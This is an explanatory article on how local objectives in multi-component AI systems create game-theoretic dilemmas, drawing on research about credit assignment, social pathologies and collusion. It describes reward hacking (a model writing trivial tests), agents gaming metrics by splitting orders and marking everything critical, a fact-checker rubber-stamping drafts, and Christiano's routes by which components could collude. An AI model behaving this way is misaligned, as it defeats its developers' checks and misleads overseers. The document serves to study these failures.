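# Unintended incentives and dilemmas created by local objectives in multi-component AI systems

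## How local objectives turn an AI system into a game

A multi-component AI system is one in which several separately adjustable parts work together on one task. In an ordinary example, a user asks a research assistant what caused a semiconductor shortage. A planner splits the question into pieces and gives each to a sub-agent, a language model that works on that piece alone. The sub-agents call a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and returns the passages that best match a query. A writer then turns the findings into a report. The developer wants a good report but has probably not trained or instructed any single part to produce one. The retriever scores well when its passages match the query, a sub-agent when it answers its piece quickly, and the writer when its prose reads well and every claim has a citation. Because each part's score depends partly on what the other parts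 do, the system is a game in the economist's sense, although nobody designed it as one.

Here, a component is any part of an AI system that a developer can train, tune or instruct separately. Its local objective is the measure the developer uses to train, tune, instruct or judge it, including any penalty for time, cost or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The system objective is what the developer wants from the whole system. Many systems have an orchestrator, a model that divides the task and delegates the parts. In the research assistant, the planner is the orchestrator.

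Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial assistant of this kind, which runs on the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and creates sub-agents that search in parallel, and a separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources. Each sub-agent needs its own objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on its task. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement beat a single agent running on the lead agent's model by 90.2%, but the company's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

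### Why each component gets its own measure

Scoring every component by the finished report would avoid much of the trouble, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Optimas*, a method for tuning multi-component systems, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) explain that comparing just two candidate outputs from one component requires running everything downstream on each candidate, repeating the runs because the results vary, and averaging the final scores. A developer tuning four components with ten possible settings each would also have 10,000 combinations to consider, compared with 40 settings if each component could be scored alone.

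The system's score also arrives late, after a long chain of text, as one number for all the components. If the report gets a date wrong, the retriever may have returned an outdated page, a sub-agent may have misread a good one, or the planner may never have asked for the date. Working out how much each component contributed to the result is called credit assignment. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), this is harder with language models than in older multi-agent systems, because credit has to be assigned to roles, messages, tool calls, and even the orchestrator's decision to create a sub-agent.

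Many training methods give all agents the same final reward instead of working out what each one contributed, as *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) notes, while others use a task-specific reward for each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that under a shared reward, an agent that contributed little, or did harm, receives the same learning signal as the agent that did the work. A local measure avoids both the confusion over who contributed what and the delay of waiting for a final result. For example, a developer can test a retriever on a few hundred labelled queries in a morning.

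There is some evidence that modules trained separately work less well together than modules trained jointly. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments on question-answering systems with up to three trained modules (a query rewriter, a document selector and an answer generator). Adding joint training after supervised training of the modules improved results on every dataset. The paper suggests that the separately trained modules fit each other poorly, especially on questions that need facts from several documents. That is plausible, but some of the gain may simply come from the extra training.

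### Components as players

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a set of strategies Sᵢ for each player i, and a payoff function uᵢ that gives player i a number for every combination of strategies. In an AI system, the players are the components. A component's strategies are the behaviours that training, tuning or instruction could give it, such as returning more passages or checking a source. Its payoff function is its local objective.

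A local objective can shape a retriever's behaviour even if the retriever doesn't want anything. Some process, whether training, a search over prompts or a developer picking the better-scoring version, only has to keep the behaviours that score higher. The next section covers the empirical question of how strongly real components respond.

The game also depends on what each player can observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) starts from the context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. When a sub-agent reads pages and reports back, the orchestrator's window usually contains only a summary, without the pages or the reasoning behind it. Economists know the same problem from employment, where an employer who sees only results cannot tell hard work from luck. Wu and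 colleagues observe that components early in the chain may also lack information about which inputs work well for the components after them.

Suppose two sub-agents, A and B, write their findings into shared notes, and each can either check its sources first or skip the check. The developer scores both on the quality of the notes, minus a penalty for time. Both start with 2 points, each check adds 2 points to both scores, and the sub-agent that makes the check loses 3 points for the time it takes. These numbers are invented. In each cell, the first number is A's score and the second is B's.

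| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B checks, A scores 3 by checking and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A scores 1 by checking and 2 by skipping. A component's best response is the behaviour that gives it the highest score, given what the others do. Skipping is A's best response in either case, and the same is true for B. So both skip and score 2, although they would each have scored 3 if both had checked. Their behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no component can raise its own score by changing alone.

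This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. It is the simplest social dilemma, a situation in which an action benefits each party by its own measure but leaves all of them worse off if they all take it.

The dilemma arises because A's own score leaves out the 2 points that A's check gives B. Economists call such an effect an externality. If a check gives each sub-agent b points and subtracts c points from the checker's score, checking raises the checker's score only if b is greater than c, but it raises the total whenever 2b is greater than c. When c is between b and 2b, skipping the check therefore gives the checker a higher score but lowers the total. With n sub-agents, this range runs from b to nb, so the dilemma arises for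 more values of c in a bigger team.

Hao and colleagues define a player's deviation gain as the most it could add to its own payoff by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. Each sub-agent's deviation gain is 1 point when both check and zero when both skip. A system's joint incentives are the deviation gains of all its components.

### Limits and objectives

A resource limit restricts what an AI system can do, but it creates no incentive on its own because it doesn't make any behaviour within the limit score better than another. For example, Anthropic's lead agent has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The system cuts off anything beyond that, so the lead agent saves its plan to an external memory at the start.

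Anthropic also used a language model as a judge, with a rubric that covered factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and "tool efficiency", meaning whether the system used the right tools a reasonable number of times. Tool efficiency is an objective because two runs that stay within every limit can still get different scores. Anthropic's judge graded the whole system's output, but a developer who scored a single sub-agent on tool efficiency would have given that sub-agent a local objective.

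In the notation above, a limit shapes the strategy sets Sᵢ and an objective shapes the payoffs uᵢ. Rauba and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing the rules of games. In that field, a decision rule restricts which outcomes are feasible, and a transfer rule attaches rewards and penalties to those outcomes.

A context limit or a time limit creates an incentive only when someone optimises something under it. Suppose a retriever always returns fifty passages because of a fixed setting. The writer's context window may overflow and the report may suffer, but this is just a bad setting, and a developer can fix it by lowering the number. Now suppose the developer tunes the number of passages for recall, the share of the relevant documents that the retriever finds. Recall never falls when the retriever returns more passages,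 so the tuning raises the number until it meets some limit. The retriever's score does not account for what the extra passages crowd out of the writer's window. This combination of a limit and optimisation underlies the context-window game, discussed later, in which components choose between condensing their output and passing it on raw.

Some rules are hard to classify as objectives or limits. Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system created 50 sub-agents for simple queries, so Anthropic added effort guidelines to its prompts, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding. These guidelines belong with the objectives because the model may not follow them, whereas a ten-call cap enforced by the surrounding software would be a limit.

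### Jensen and Lesser's social pathologies

Computer scientists studied this problem well before language models. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) considers a system S of n agents, A = a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, in an environment E. State variables describe each agent (its resources, knowledge and ways of reasoning) and the environment, which includes any shared resources. Each agent has a performance Pᵢ = f(A, E) and the system has a performance Pₛ = f(A, E). Importantly, each agent's performance depends on the state of every agent, not just its own. The agents may have only partial information about each other. They learn by altering their own state to raise Pᵢ, and the paper considers only cases where this learning succeeds.

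Designers then usually rely on what Jensen and Lesser call the local improvement assumption, which states that if the performance of all other agents stays the same, improving the local performance of one or more agents improves the performance of the system. This does not imply that the resulting system is the best possible. In the simplest case, the system's performance Pₛ is the sum of the agents' local performances Pᵢ.

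In that simplest case, where system performance is the sum of the agents' scores, the assumption is always true if taken literally, because when one agent's score rises and no other score changes, the total rises by the same amount. But the other scores can change. When A stops checking its sources, B's score drops from 3 to 1 even though B does nothing differently. Jensen and Lesser clearly mean to count cases like this as failures of the assumption, so it is more useful to assume that the other agents' behaviour stays fixed while their scores can change. On that reading, the assumption fails here because A's switch adds 1 point to its own score but takes 2 from B's, lowering the total from 6 to 5.

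Jensen and Lesser set aside simple violations, such as a poorly designed local measure or a computer virus. They reserve the term "social pathology" for a system behaviour in which two or more agents interact so that improving local performance fails to improve system performance. Nobody can find one by inspecting a single agent. The boundary is blurrier than they suggest, since one could also call the time penalty in the source-checking game a poorly designed measure. They sort social pathologies into four types by what one agent's change disturbs.

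In a tragedy of the commons, agents affect one another through a resource in their shared environment. Each agent does better by using more of the resource, but this lowers its value for all the others out of proportion to the extra use. The classic example is a pasture on which each herdsman grazes too many cattle. Another is a group of diners who split the bill evenly, so each has a reason to order the expensive dish. Jensen and Lesser also work through the example of a crowded computer processor, and mention memory and communication channels. But when agents post their findings to a common store, one agent's effort may help everybody, which Jensen and Lesser call a "blessing of the commons".

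Lock-in occurs when agents do better individually by adopting the beliefs or methods of the others, and the group loses the diversity that would have helped it adapt to a sudden change or survive an attack. Small differences at the start can decide which method spreads, and the winner may perform worse than an alternative would if everyone adopted that instead. Sub-agents rewarded for agreeing with the majority would be vulnerable to lock-in, and a developer who ran five of them would in effect get one opinion.

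In cycling, a change by one agent makes it worthwhile for another to change, which gives the first a reason to change again, and the system never settles. Jensen and Lesser's main example is the arms race. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from retail. A retailer's stock agent maximises the share of customer orders it can fill, and its cash agent minimises the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent builds up three months of buffer stock, so the cash agent delays purchase orders. The stock agent responds by marking every order "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and swings between empty shelves and overstock, while both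 agents do fine by their own metrics.

Blocking occurs when an agent occupies a role that only one agent can fill and so keeps out another, even though the system would do better with a different arrangement. Jensen and Lesser compare this to a species that cannot spread into a region because another already fills its niche there. A planner could cause blocking by sending every medical question to the sub-agent that happened to answer the first one well, since a better sub-agent would never get one to answer.

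The four problems call for different remedies. A tragedy of the commons resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and Jensen and Lesser mention prices on the shared resource as a common solution. A price would do little for agents locked into the wrong method, because their problem is that several equilibria exist and the group is in a poor one. It would not obviously help in the retailer's case either, because every fix provokes another countermove.

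Jensen and Lesser say that a designer can guarantee the local improvement assumption by making the agents independent, so that no agent's actions can affect another's performance. Such a system cannot exhibit these pathologies, but it also has none of the beneficial interactions that are the reason for combining agents. For example, a writer that the retriever's output could not affect would have no sources.

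*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a worker's local incentives can differ from the system's when workers are only partly independent. It models the utility of an orchestrator's team as the sum of the workers' local payoffs plus a coupling term for each pair of workers whose subtasks interact. No coupling term is larger than κ in size, and no worker interacts with more than d others. When one worker changes its output, each of its coupling terms can shift by at most 2κ, so the change in system utility differs from the change in the worker's own payoff by at most 2dκ. If κ is zero, the workers are independent and the two changes are equal. If κ is 0.1 and d is 3, the changes can differ by up to 0.6. A local gain of 1 must then raise the system's utility by at least 0.4, but a local gain of 0.5 may lower it by as much as 0.1. Because only local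 gains above 2dκ are guaranteed to help the system, the orchestrator has a reason to divide tasks where the pieces interact least. The result assumes that the local payoffs are part of the system's utility, so it doesn't apply to a token penalty that a developer added for convenience and that corresponds to nothing the user values.

Wu and colleagues try to make the assumption hold by training a separate reward for each component. An output with a higher local reward should then lead to at least as high an expected score for the system, provided the later components stay the same. When one component changes, the rewards for the others can become outdated, so the method keeps refitting them.

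### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion under one developer

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far their objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Their definition of conflict covers any outcome that could be changed to benefit some agent without making any other worse off, so it includes the equilibrium of the source-checking game. Collusion is cooperation that the designer or society does not want.

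Their demonstration of miscoordination used two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though both models were doing what they had been trained to do. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Anthropic saw a milder version of this problem when its lead agent gave sub-agents vague instructions about the semiconductor shortage. One sub-agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

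Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, but warn that conflict may get worse with capability, because in conflict the agents' objectives themselves differ from the outcome people want. Conflict is the main concern for systems with local objectives. Collusion matters when a developer deliberately sets components against each other. For example, if a writer and a fact-checker both score better when drafts pass on the first attempt, the checker can raise both scores by approving drafts without checking them properly, which defeats the purpose of having a checker.

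Hammond and colleagues think that agents with a common objective are most likely to arise where a single owner deploys several of them on one task. That holds only if the owner has actually given them one objective. Reid and colleagues study what they call governed systems, in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. They still list mixed motives among the main failure modes of these systems. They rate exposure to mixed motives highest for networks, like the retailer's, of long-running agents that each look after their own domain, and lower for a central orchestrator with delegates, like the research assistant.

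A developer who owns the whole system can rewrite every component's objective, which no one can do in a market of rival firms. Hammond and colleagues caution that changing the agents' objectives will probably not help when rival private actors build the agents independently. Hao and colleagues describe a mixed-motive payoff as α times a player's private payoff plus (1 − α) times a team payoff. In the source-checking game, suppose the team payoff is the sum of both scores. A check lowers the checker's own score by 1 point and raises the sum by 1, so checking increases the checker's mixed payoff when α is below one half. A single developer can easily set α that low for every component, but at α = 0 every component is back on the late, shared score that made local objectives attractive.

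## What makes a component respond to its objective

Developers use three processes that make a component respond to its local objective. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Search tries different prompts and settings and keeps whichever score best, without changing the weights. In run-time reasoning, the developer tells a language model its goal, and the model works out how to meet it during the task. All three may act on the same component, but they differ in what they can exploit and how quickly.

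### Training, search and run-time reasoning

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a model on a score. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely, whether they scored well because they were good or because the measure had a gap. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score through behaviour its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) separates single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear, from multi-step hacks, in which at least two actions raise the reward only in combination. A component can learn multi-step hacks when its reward covers later steps as well as the current one. Training is usually the slowest of the three processes, but it can find strategies that nobody had thought of. *MONA* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol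 looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over.

Search is common because many systems cannot be trained as one piece. In a single neural network, every layer passes back a signal about how to reduce the error. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains that systems built from several interacting components lack this signal, so developers use other methods, such as having a second language model criticise a prompt and suggest changes. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) describes a search that chooses all the agents' prompts together to minimise the expected error on the final task. Some optimisers work more narrowly. *CEPO* (2026) includes instructions for an optimiser that rewrites one agent's prompt from that agent's inputs and outputs alone, without relying on "downstream corrections". Such an optimiser cannot tell whether a new prompt makes the next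 agent's work harder. *TextResNet* (2026) has its optimiser ignore feedback that belongs to other components, so that a component doesn't adapt to mistakes that were not its own.

Prompt search can improve performance quickly. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), Nguyen, Tan and colleagues kept a small language model's weights fixed and tuned only the part of its prompt that held control rules, such as not repeating an action that had just failed. After 32 trial runs, the success rate on 134 new household tasks in a text-based simulator rose from 64.2% to 76.1%. The same kind of search found nothing worth keeping on a shopping benchmark. Search can exploit anything a sentence or setting can express, including accidents of wording. *EvolveRouter* (2026) cites evidence that, among rephrasings of a prompt with the same meaning, the worst can perform close to random. The rules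 that Nguyen and colleagues' search found sensibly corrected real mistakes, so search doesn't always lead to gaming.

A component that reasons about its goal at run time can change its behaviour on the first run. Anthropic relied on this when it wrote effort guidelines into its agents' prompts. A model that has been given a goal can pursue it using anything in its context window, including its remaining budget, a description of how a judge will grade it, and messages from other components. Because the model responds to the wording of the goal rather than to a score, a sub-agent told to "be quick" may skip a check even if nobody measures its speed.

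### Harm without strategy

A component can damage the system without acting strategically, and even when its own work has no flaw. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Google engineers (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), calls the underlying problem entanglement. A model that combines several inputs adjusts to all of them at once, so a change in one input alters how much weight the others should have. The paper sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a retriever gives every passage a confidence score that is 20 points too high, and a developer has tuned the writer to discard anything below 70. If the retriever's team corrects the scores, the report will get worse because the writer will discard passages that it used to keep.

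Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades, in which engineers build a second model to correct the output of the first, and sometimes a third to correct the second. This can lead to an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the system worse, so engineers would have to change several models together. Averaging the predictions of several models carries a similar risk. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, so the result may get worse if one model becomes more accurate but its remaining mistakes match the others'.

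*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines this problem precisely. An upstream model produces output that a downstream model uses as input. A self-defeating improvement occurs when a new version of the upstream model does better on its own test, but at least one downstream model does worse on its own test, even after engineers retrain that downstream model on the new output. The retriever example would therefore not count if retuning the writer's threshold solved the problem.

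"Fixes That Fail" splits the downstream model's excess error, compared with the best possible model, into three parts. Upstream error occurs when the upstream output lacks information that the downstream task needs. For example, an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, so a downstream model can no longer use its output to identify breeds. Downstream approximation error occurs when the downstream model is too simple to use the output, for instance because it can only separate categories with a straight line. Downstream estimation error occurs when the downstream model could use the output but has too few examples to learn how. An upgrade is self-defeating when it increases one of these errors by more than it reduces the others.

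If one of two upstream models improves by becoming identical to the other, the downstream model loses the extra information that came from their differences. This could happen when a developer tunes two sub-agents separately on the same set of questions.

Wu, Guo and colleagues' main experiment used a system like those in self-driving cars. It takes images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, the distance each point shifts between the two images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones. Two detectors then use the resulting 3D map to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced a disparity model trained to minimise depth errors with one trained to minimise disparity errors. They also judged the model by its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21.

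The detectors, which used either the Point-RCNN or the Frustum PointNet design, mostly got worse as measured by average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

| Detector | With old disparity model | With improved disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
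| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The losses on cars are small and probably come from upstream error. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away. The pedestrian result is odder because the test only counted pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, and this seems to have made them worse at detecting nearby ones. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new disparity model gave better results than the old one with both detectors. With Point-RCNN, though, it scored only 34.2, about the same as the original system.

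More recent evidence, from systems that use language models, is more limited. *ADOPT* (2025) notes that changing the prompt for one step of a pipeline may alter what later steps receive. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and revises itself over repeated rounds. In one round, it accepted seven changes at once, each of which was safe individually. The balance of its decisions flipped, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not fix this. This happened in one configuration, so it does not show how often individually safe changes combine badly.

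Nguyen and colleagues also found that separate improvements failed to add up, but because there were too few trial runs, not because the components interfered with each other. They divided an agent's prompt into four parts (role, strategy, format and control rules). The gains from tuning each part alone summed to 16.4 percentage points, most of it from the control rules, but tuning all four in turn gained only 1.5 points. The second experiment split 64 trial runs evenly between the parts, and 16 runs each were too few for the optimiser to accept any change. All four parts stayed blank and the final prompt was identical to the original, so even the 1.5 points must be noise.

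### Two agents that revise the same answer

The examples so far involve a change to one component. Two components can also pull a shared output in different directions indefinitely. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, analyse two agents, W and U, that take turns revising an answer. The answer is a list of numbers, W's target is w\*, and U's target is u\*. On each turn, an agent takes the other's latest version and moves it a small step towards its own target:

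wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − w\*)

uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − u\*)

Here η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U come from the examples in each agent's prompt and determine how strongly the agent corrects errors in each direction. The correction is strong in directions where the examples vary a lot.

If the targets differ, the exchange generally settles at a point that satisfies neither agent. For very small steps, this point is a weighted average of the targets. Suppose the answer is a single number, W's target is 0, U's target is 10, and W pushes three times as hard. The answer settles at 2.5, leaving an error of 2.5 for W and 7.5 for U. Further turns don't help because each agent undoes the other's last step. In this model, the remaining errors depend on the gap between the targets and how hard each agent pushes in each direction, relative to the other, so a developer who knew both could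 calculate the errors before running the agents. Doubling the gap doubles both errors. Cosentino and colleagues state that the errors are equal whenever each agent pushes equally in all directions, but their formula gives this result only if the two agents also push equally hard, as the example shows.

At this resting point, either agent could reduce its own error by taking a bigger step, so it is not a Nash equilibrium in the sense used earlier. The agents stay there because each follows a fixed rule. If U's rule takes a full step in exactly the direction W is pushing, U reaches its target and W is left with all the error. Cosentino and colleagues present this as an attack, but a developer could also cause it accidentally by giving a reviewer much more power to edit than a writer has.

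In a variation, U has no fixed target and instead picks a new one each turn to help W. The answer then moves straight to W's target. Cosentino and colleagues stress that U does not need to know w\* in advance. However, U does need to know S_W and W's latest move, from which it can work out w\*.

Their agents were mostly one-layer models trained to imitate gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes small steps to reduce an error, on a linear regression problem. They also ran the attack with GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model, and the results matched the theory. But they gave it the formula and the exact matrices, and asked it to return the next step as a list of numbers. This tests whether the model can do the calculation, and is little evidence of how it would behave as an editor. Deployed agents make large, discrete changes over a few turns, and they can notice a disagreement,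 give way or ask the orchestrator. If a fact-checker keeps adding qualifications and an editor keeps cutting for length, it's reasonable to expect a draft that is longer than the editor wants and less careful than the checker wants. The theory can't reliably predict how much longer. The compromise may also be what the developer wanted, in which case the remaining errors don't make the system worse.

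### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

Entanglement and the exchange between W and U can both occur without any component planning. A more worrying possibility is that components with different objectives learn to help each other at the designer's expense. This possibility is central to a dispute between the AI safety theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, Christiano quotes Yudkowsky's warning that someone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI should not "imagine you can do it safely with 2 or more AIs". Yudkowsky adds that someone who really understood which computations give the right answer would not need to imagine them spread across several people.

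Christiano replies that the "people" are only a metaphor for parts of a system that designers optimise for different objectives. Designers do this because they cannot express what they really want as feedback a learning algorithm could use. He points out that self-driving cars already have separate objectives for vision, control and route planning, but no precise definition of driving well.

He takes the risk of collusion more seriously and illustrates it with a game. Each day, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the interfering agent gains 1. Each agent maximises its total score over time, with later points counting for less. Each agent gains by stopping the other, so it might seem that no cookies will disappear.

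Suppose both agents try to steal. If neither interferes with the other, each scores 1. If only one interferes, it scores 2 and the other loses 2. If both interfere, each loses 1. Interfering is the best response on any single day, as defecting is in a prisoner's dilemma, but here the designer wants the agents to do it. Over many days, the agents have a reason to keep a truce in which neither interferes. Suppose one act of interference ends the truce for good and nobody steals again. An agent that interferes gets 2 points once, while an agent that keeps the truce gets 1 point every day. Keeping the truce is worth at least as much as breaking it if each day counts for at least half as much as the day before.

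Preventing repeated play does not close every route. Christiano lists several others:

- The agents could commit in advance to interfere only if the other does.
- If they can inspect each other's reasoning, they could adopt false beliefs or alter their own policies to make such a commitment credible.
- They could use any observation of each other as a channel for messages.
- One could predict the other's choice by simulating it, or simply by knowing how it reasons.

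On a pessimistic view, a system with one part optimised for X and another for Y will end up pursuing some mixture of the two, whatever barriers the designer puts between the parts.

Christiano doubts this because of how common training methods work. Let f be a component that receives an input B and chooses an action f(B), and let ℓ be the loss, a score that training tries to make small. Gradient descent takes the input that actually occurred, checks how small changes to f would have altered the loss on that same input, and moves f in the better direction. It gives f no credit for having caused an easier input to arrive. For problems with a convex shape, where there are no misleading local optima, a theorem makes this precise. Over n rounds, for any alternative component f′:

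Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(n)

The extra term R(n), called regret, grows more slowly than n, so its average per round shrinks towards zero. (Christiano's text has the inequality reversed, which would be correct for a reward but not for a loss.) The theorem measures the loss of f′ on the inputs that f actually received. In a hundred days of truce, each agent earns 100 points. An agent that interfered on those days, with the other still stealing and never retaliating, would have earned 200. The algorithm compares these two totals, so it pushes the agent to interfere, even though interfering would end the truce in practice.

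The same reasoning applies to Christiano's example of a self-driving car. Suppose the designers score the control system using the vision system's output, perhaps a judgement of whether the ride looks comfortable. It would be very bad if the vision system learned to distort its output to raise that score. Training the vision system only on its accuracy on each image gives it no incentive to do this, but training both systems on the comfort score directly rewards distortion.

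Christiano concedes that designers who combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals should expect a mixture of those goals. He also accepts that training might produce a model that is itself an optimiser and colludes for its own reasons. The theorem cannot rule this out for neural networks, whose training problems are not convex.

### Training on long-run outcomes

Christiano's reply depends on judging each action by its immediate result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this is as easy to ensure as it sounds. In their terms, an incentive is present when a behaviour would raise a learner's score, and hidden if the learner still would not learn that behaviour. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring stays the same.

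In one of their tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The learner is set to count only its current reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up some of that reward to improve its own future inputs, which Christiano says single-action training does not encourage.

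Ordinary learning algorithms without an outer loop passed this test, defecting almost every time. Population-based training adds an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop added, learners that happened to cooperate tended to be in better situations and score higher, so the loop copied them. In large populations, the learners often cooperated even though each one still counted only its current reward.

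Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can learn to cooperate even without an outer loop. It did so in 10 of 30 runs when given a particular starting state and an artificial first memory, but always learned to defect without them. It learned to cooperate because a learner that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, and so tends to receive better rewards.

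The result for population-based training matters for systems built from language models because developers routinely use outer loops. A developer who runs ten versions of a sub-agent for a week and keeps the one with the best average is selecting on long-run results, even if every version was trained one answer at a time. If one version's answers lead the planner to send it easier questions, its average will rise and the developer will keep it.

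Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next one to arrive. This cut cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% with small populations and very frequent copying. Context swapping didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where showing an article changed users' interests and their likelihood of returning. There, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users more. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it shows that an outer loop can amplify changes in users, but it doesn't show that real recommenders behave this way.

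Farquhar and colleagues later tested this with language models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code, which the researchers scored using those tests. They rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which trivial code could pass. Its training score rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. When the researchers rewarded each step only for its own merits, the model's training score was lower but its code was much better.

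Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, combines single-step training with an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. They prove that this gives an agent an incentive to control only its current situation and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also gives it an incentive to control all later ones. The overseer must judge each action without seeing how it turned out. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacks could return. In principle, they could also return if a developer fits local rewards to the system's final score, as Wu and colleagues do in *Optimas*, and that score has gaps. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and it may stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems.

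Both experiments support Christiano's claim about single-action training, but they also show how easily a developer can create training conditions that the claim doesn't cover. They provide less evidence about run-time reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. Most ways to collude in the cookie game also require agents that can reason about each other, which language models can do. If a developer trains two sub-agents one answer at a time, then gives each a standing goal and lets them share a message history, the sub-agents are back in something close to the repeated game.

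## Shared latency, compute and context budgets

In an example from Jensen and Lesser, ten agents share a processor that can do 100 units of work. Switching between agents uses 2 units per agent, or 20 in all, which leaves 80 for useful computation. Each agent needs 8, so the processor is exactly full. If an eleventh agent joins, switching takes 22 units, which leaves only 78 of the 88 that the agents now need.

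Suppose the agents divide the useful units equally. The newcomer goes from nothing to about 7.1 units, while the other ten drop from 8 to 7.1 units each, losing about 9.1 in total. A developer who looked only at the newcomer's output would see an improvement, and every further agent would gain in the same way. Even a 49th agent would get a small share, although the whole group would then have only 2 useful units to divide.

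A shared budget creates an externality because the component that uses more of it gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the harm. This doesn't happen while the budget has spare capacity, so with five agents on the processor, a sixth would slow nobody down. Jensen and Lesser attribute the problem to a lack of spare capacity combined with an overhead that grows with use. Without the overhead, an eleventh agent would still take computation from the others, but the total computation available to the agents would stay the same.

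*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured contention for computing resources in systems built on language models, using several kinds of task at rates from 0.5 to 6 requests per second. The remote language model answered about as quickly at every rate, but the tools on the local machine competed for its processor and disk. A question-answering task that searched documents locally used all of the processor's capacity at 1 request per second. A coding benchmark did so only at 4, but still slowed down a lot because it wrote so much to disk. The tests replayed recorded model outputs, so they measure how much requests slow each other down, not how agents respond to the slowdown. The results suggest that a retriever that runs an unnecessary second search could slow a code-testing tool on the same machine, even if the two never exchange a message.

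### The context-window game

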